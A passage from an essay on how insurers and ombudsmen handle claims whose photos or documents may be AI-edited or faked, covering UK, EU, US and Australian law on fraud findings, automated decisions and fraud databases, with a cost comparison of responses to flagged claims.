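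One phone call would have settled that dispute. Photographs and video can be misjudged in the same way, and the person accused may have nobody to call. In September 2026, Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the British claims firm Woodgate & Clark, was worried that people were dismissing genuine claim footage as AI-made (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*).

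In the Financial Ombudsman Service's 2022 decision *DRN-3332271*, an insurer found that the metadata of two photographs of a laptop dated them after its reported theft. The owner said he had taken them months earlier for a repair. The ombudsman called the metadata of two photos a very narrow basis for a fraud finding, and found people online reporting that the dates on their photos had changed when they downloaded them from cloud storage. The insurer had good reason to investigate further, but not enough evidence to accuse him of fraud.

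In the Financial Ombudsman Service's 2026 decision *DRN-6065086*, a landlord reported a leaking boiler the day after adding the property to his policy. Metadata dated his photographs to before the cover began, and the boiler company told the insurer that someone had reported the fault before then. The landlord had also asked about waiting periods when he bought the cover, and the times in his story didn't match his messages. The ombudsman let the insurer's refusal stand. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but it would be quite a coincidence if all of them did. GDV, the German insurers' association, likewise describes insurers checking whether pictures, invoices, dates and the claimant's account fit together.

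Courts apply the same standard of proof. An insurer has to show that fraud is more likely than not, and the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5767491* adds that this requires strong evidence that the claimant knowingly said something false for gain. In 2025 Aviva failed to prove to that standard that a hotel owner had deliberately flooded a hotel during lockdown. According to HSF Kramer's *Fraudulent insurance claim under consideration*, the court wanted evidence strong enough to rule out plausible innocent explanations.

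The institution should then tell the claimant exactly what it doubts. "We are not satisfied that your documents are authentic" is too vague for an honest person to answer. If the institution instead writes "Your photograph is dated 12 March, but you told us the laptop was stolen on 9 March", he can check his phone or find the repair bill. Specific reasons can help fraudsters learn how they were caught, but an insurer can reduce this risk by disclosing the contradiction without naming the software that found it. It can also call third parties, such as a builder, before writing to the claimant, so that they have no time to agree on a story.

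If the claimant doesn't answer, the insurer can decide on the evidence it has. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5672565*, an insurer told a man its doubts about his accommodation invoices, he never replied, and the ombudsman accepted the insurer's use of the fraud term. This differs from Michigan because the insurer had already found inconsistencies in documents he had sent. Even so, it is worth trying a second channel, such as a phone call or a letter, before treating silence as an answer.

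A named employee should make the decision, with the time and authority to disagree with the software. She should record the reason as a fact about the claim that a reviewer can check, such as "the repairer removed the bumper and found no crack", rather than "detector score 0.93". An appeal should go to somebody who didn't make the first decision and can see the original file. Appeals also help the institution measure its mistakes, but they miss people who give up, so it should also review some refusals that nobody appealed.

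Reporting a claimant to a shared fraud database needs a separate decision because it does harm well beyond the claim. The couple in the laptop case learned of their fraud marker when a lender refused them a mortgage. The landlord complained that his insurer had passed on his details before he could answer its evidence. He lost, but an insurer can easily avoid that complaint by waiting for the claimant's answer.

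### A real loss with an improved photograph

Some flags correctly identify altered evidence even though the claim is true. For example, a car owner takes a dark, blurred photograph of a real dent and asks an AI tool to make the damage clearer. The tool also makes the dent look deeper. He notices but sends the image anyway because he wants to be paid quickly, and he claims £800, which is what the repair costs.

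The leading case in English law is the UK Supreme Court's *Versloot Dredging BV v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016). In January 2010, seawater flooded the engine room of a cargo ship, the *DC Merwestone*, and ruined the engine. Frustrated by the insurers' delay, a manager falsely told the insurers' solicitors that the crew had reported hearing an alarm but being unable to investigate because of the weather. The policy covered the flood whether or not this story was true, but the trial judge ruled that the owners had lost their €3.2 million claim because of the lie, a result he thought disproportionately harsh.

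The Supreme Court reversed the ruling by four to one. Lord Sumption separated wholly invented claims, real claims that were dishonestly inflated, and fully justified claims supported by a lie. Someone who inflates a claim is trying to get money he isn't owed, and loses the honest part too. Someone who lies in support of a justified claim gains only what the insurer already owed him. A lie defeats the claim only if it matters to the claimant's right to payment on the true facts, as the court eventually finds them.

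Under this rule the owner with the dent should get his £800. If he had asked for £2,000, he would get nothing.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have judged the lie by what it could achieve when the claimant told it. People usually lie to insurers because they are worried about their claims, and at that point nobody knows that the lie will turn out not to matter. *Lying to insurers* (Fearnhead, 2016) quotes his warning that people with bad or exaggerated claims could lie "with virtual impunity". CPB Law's *Fraudulent devices and collateral lies* reports that a director of the Association of British Insurers said the decision "flies in the face" of efforts against fraud. Lord Sumption replied that preventing wasted investigation isn't the rule's purpose. That answer is convincing for a claim about one ship, but somewhat less so for an insurer that has to investigate thousands of improved photographs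 of real dents.

But the claimant still has to prove his loss, and a lie makes that harder. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's 2024 decision *DRN-4966568*, a traveller reported that pickpockets had taken his cash. Asked for proof of address, he sent an altered phone bill. He later said he had changed only the phone number, because he feared the adviser was a scammer, but the original bill showed that he had changed more than that, including the address. He argued that his address was irrelevant to whether the theft was real. The ombudsman upheld the refusal of the claim, the cancellation of the policy and the fraud marker, and thought the false bill cast doubt on the rest of his account.

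Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer needn't pay a fraudulent claim, can recover anything it has already paid on it, and can end the policy from the date of the fraudulent act. The Act doesn't define a fraudulent claim, which is why *Versloot* matters. Insurers can try to write a stricter rule into the policy. 7KBW, whose barristers acted for the hotel owner, reports in *Malhotra Leisure Ltd v Aviva Insurance Ltd* (2025) that the judge in the hotel case gave non-binding guidance on such clauses. They should generally catch only lies that relate directly to the claim, are meant to improve its prospects, and could have improved them significantly. A photograph altered to show a deeper dent could well meet that test, so claimants should read the policy before relying on *Versloot*.

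Australian courts have disagreed about a very similar case. Burglars forced their way into a home, and the claimant further damaged the door and lock before photographing them for the insurer. A South Australian court held in 1982 that a valid claim doesn't become fraudulent just because someone supports it with false evidence. In 2001 an appeal court in Victoria said this decision was wrong.

American policies are often stricter. Debevoise gives the typical wording, which voids the whole policy if the policyholder intentionally misrepresents a material fact in connection with a claim. Courts have generally treated a lie as material if it could have influenced the insurer's investigation, even when it turned out not to matter. In a 1982 case described in the UK Supreme Court judgment, a man falsely denied moving his furniture out shortly before his house burned down. He lost, and the court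 did not have to decide whether he was behind the fire. Some states, including Texas, have changed this by statute. Debevoise says insurers often pay the undisputed part when the proof of fraud isn't definitive, partly because a court may penalise them for refusing a legitimate loss.

### Claimants who use a chatbot

Much of this editing won't feel like lying to the person doing it. In Verisk's survey, about half of consumers accepted brightening a photograph to show damage. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) reports that 53% of insurers believed at least half of the policyholders who alter pictures don't realise it may count as fraud. Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, puts some of the responsibility on insurers and technology companies.

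A chatbot may change more than the claimant asked. If she asks it to tidy a builder's quote, it may fill in a missing date or round a figure up. An honest mistake isn't fraud, but the lie in *Versloot* was a reckless untruth rather than a planned deceit, so a claimant who sends a document without reading it is taking a risk. She is much safer if she also sends the original and says what she used the chatbot for. The flooded flat owner could explain herself because she still had the builder's own quotes.

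Insurers can prevent many of these cases with a sentence beside the upload button, asking for unedited originals and saying that a dark or blurred picture is fine. They shouldn't object if a claimant uses a chatbot to help word a letter, because this is useful to people who write English badly.

### Legal limits on automated decisions and fraud databases

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a firm can't use software alone to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person unless a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where a contract or consent allows it, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Having an employee approve whatever the software recommends may not be enough to avoid these rules. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest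 court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a score from software that detects fake evidence.

Britain loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms can now make most such decisions by software alone, but they must tell people about them and let them respond, get human review and contest the outcome. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, which matters for injury and travel claims.

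The United States has no general federal right to human review. Constitutional due process requires state agencies to give people notice and a fair chance to respond before taking away benefits, and the Michigan claimants sued on that basis. State claims-handling rules commonly require private insurers to investigate reasonably and explain any refusal.

Cifas, which runs Britain's main fraud database, requires members to have evidence clear enough to support a report to the police, and a fraud marker normally stays on file for six years. Data protection law in Britain and the EU lets people see what a database holds about them and have errors corrected. In 2022 the Dutch regulator fined the country's tax authority €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist that held people's details illegally, often on weak grounds. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in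 reports that companies use to refuse credit or insurance cover, but it gives less help to people whose claims an insurer has refused.

### Refusing, reducing or asking for better evidence

Suppose an insurer flags 100 claims for £2,000 each. Of these, 85 are honest, and the other 15 come from people with a real £800 dent who edited the photograph to show £2,000 of damage. The insurer can act on the flag alone or first send an adjuster, who costs an extra £70 a visit and always sees the true damage. The table is based on the assumption that 5% of honest claimants can't arrange a visit and go unpaid.

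| Response | Not paid to the 15 who padded | Wrongly withheld from the 85 | Catch rate needed to deter padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every flagged claim | £30,000 | £170,000 | 60% |
| Pay £800 on every flagged claim | £18,000 | £102,000 | 100% |
| Visit, then pay for the damage found | £18,000 | £8,500 | 100% |
| Visit, then refuse the padded claims entirely | £30,000 | £8,500 | 60% |

The last column uses the earlier deterrence formula, assuming that faking evidence is free. Padding gains £1,200 if it works. If the insurer refuses the whole claim, a padder who is caught loses the £800 he was owed, so a 60% chance of being caught is enough to stop him. If the insurer still pays the £800, he loses nothing by trying. English courts give this as their reason for refusing inflated claims outright.

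Reducing every doubtful claim is a poor compromise, because it takes £1,200 from each honest claimant and still doesn't deter anyone who has a real loss. Reducing a claim makes sense when the evidence leaves the amount uncertain and doesn't suggest a lie.

The best first response to a flagged claim is to ask for a different kind of evidence, such as a visit, a returned item or a call to the repairer, because asking for another photograph only gives a cheat another try. Honest people can also satisfy this request more easily than other responses, provided the insurer offers an alternative to those who can't be at home or have already repaired the car.

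Refusing the claim does not penalise someone who invented the whole loss, because he was owed nothing to begin with. Deterring him takes the threat of losing his policy, a fraud marker or prosecution. The opposite case is an owner who touched up a photo of a real £800 dent and claimed £800. A visit would confirm the dent, and the insurer should then pay him, tell him that the edit caused the delay, and record that the photo was altered but the loss was real, without reporting him for fraud.
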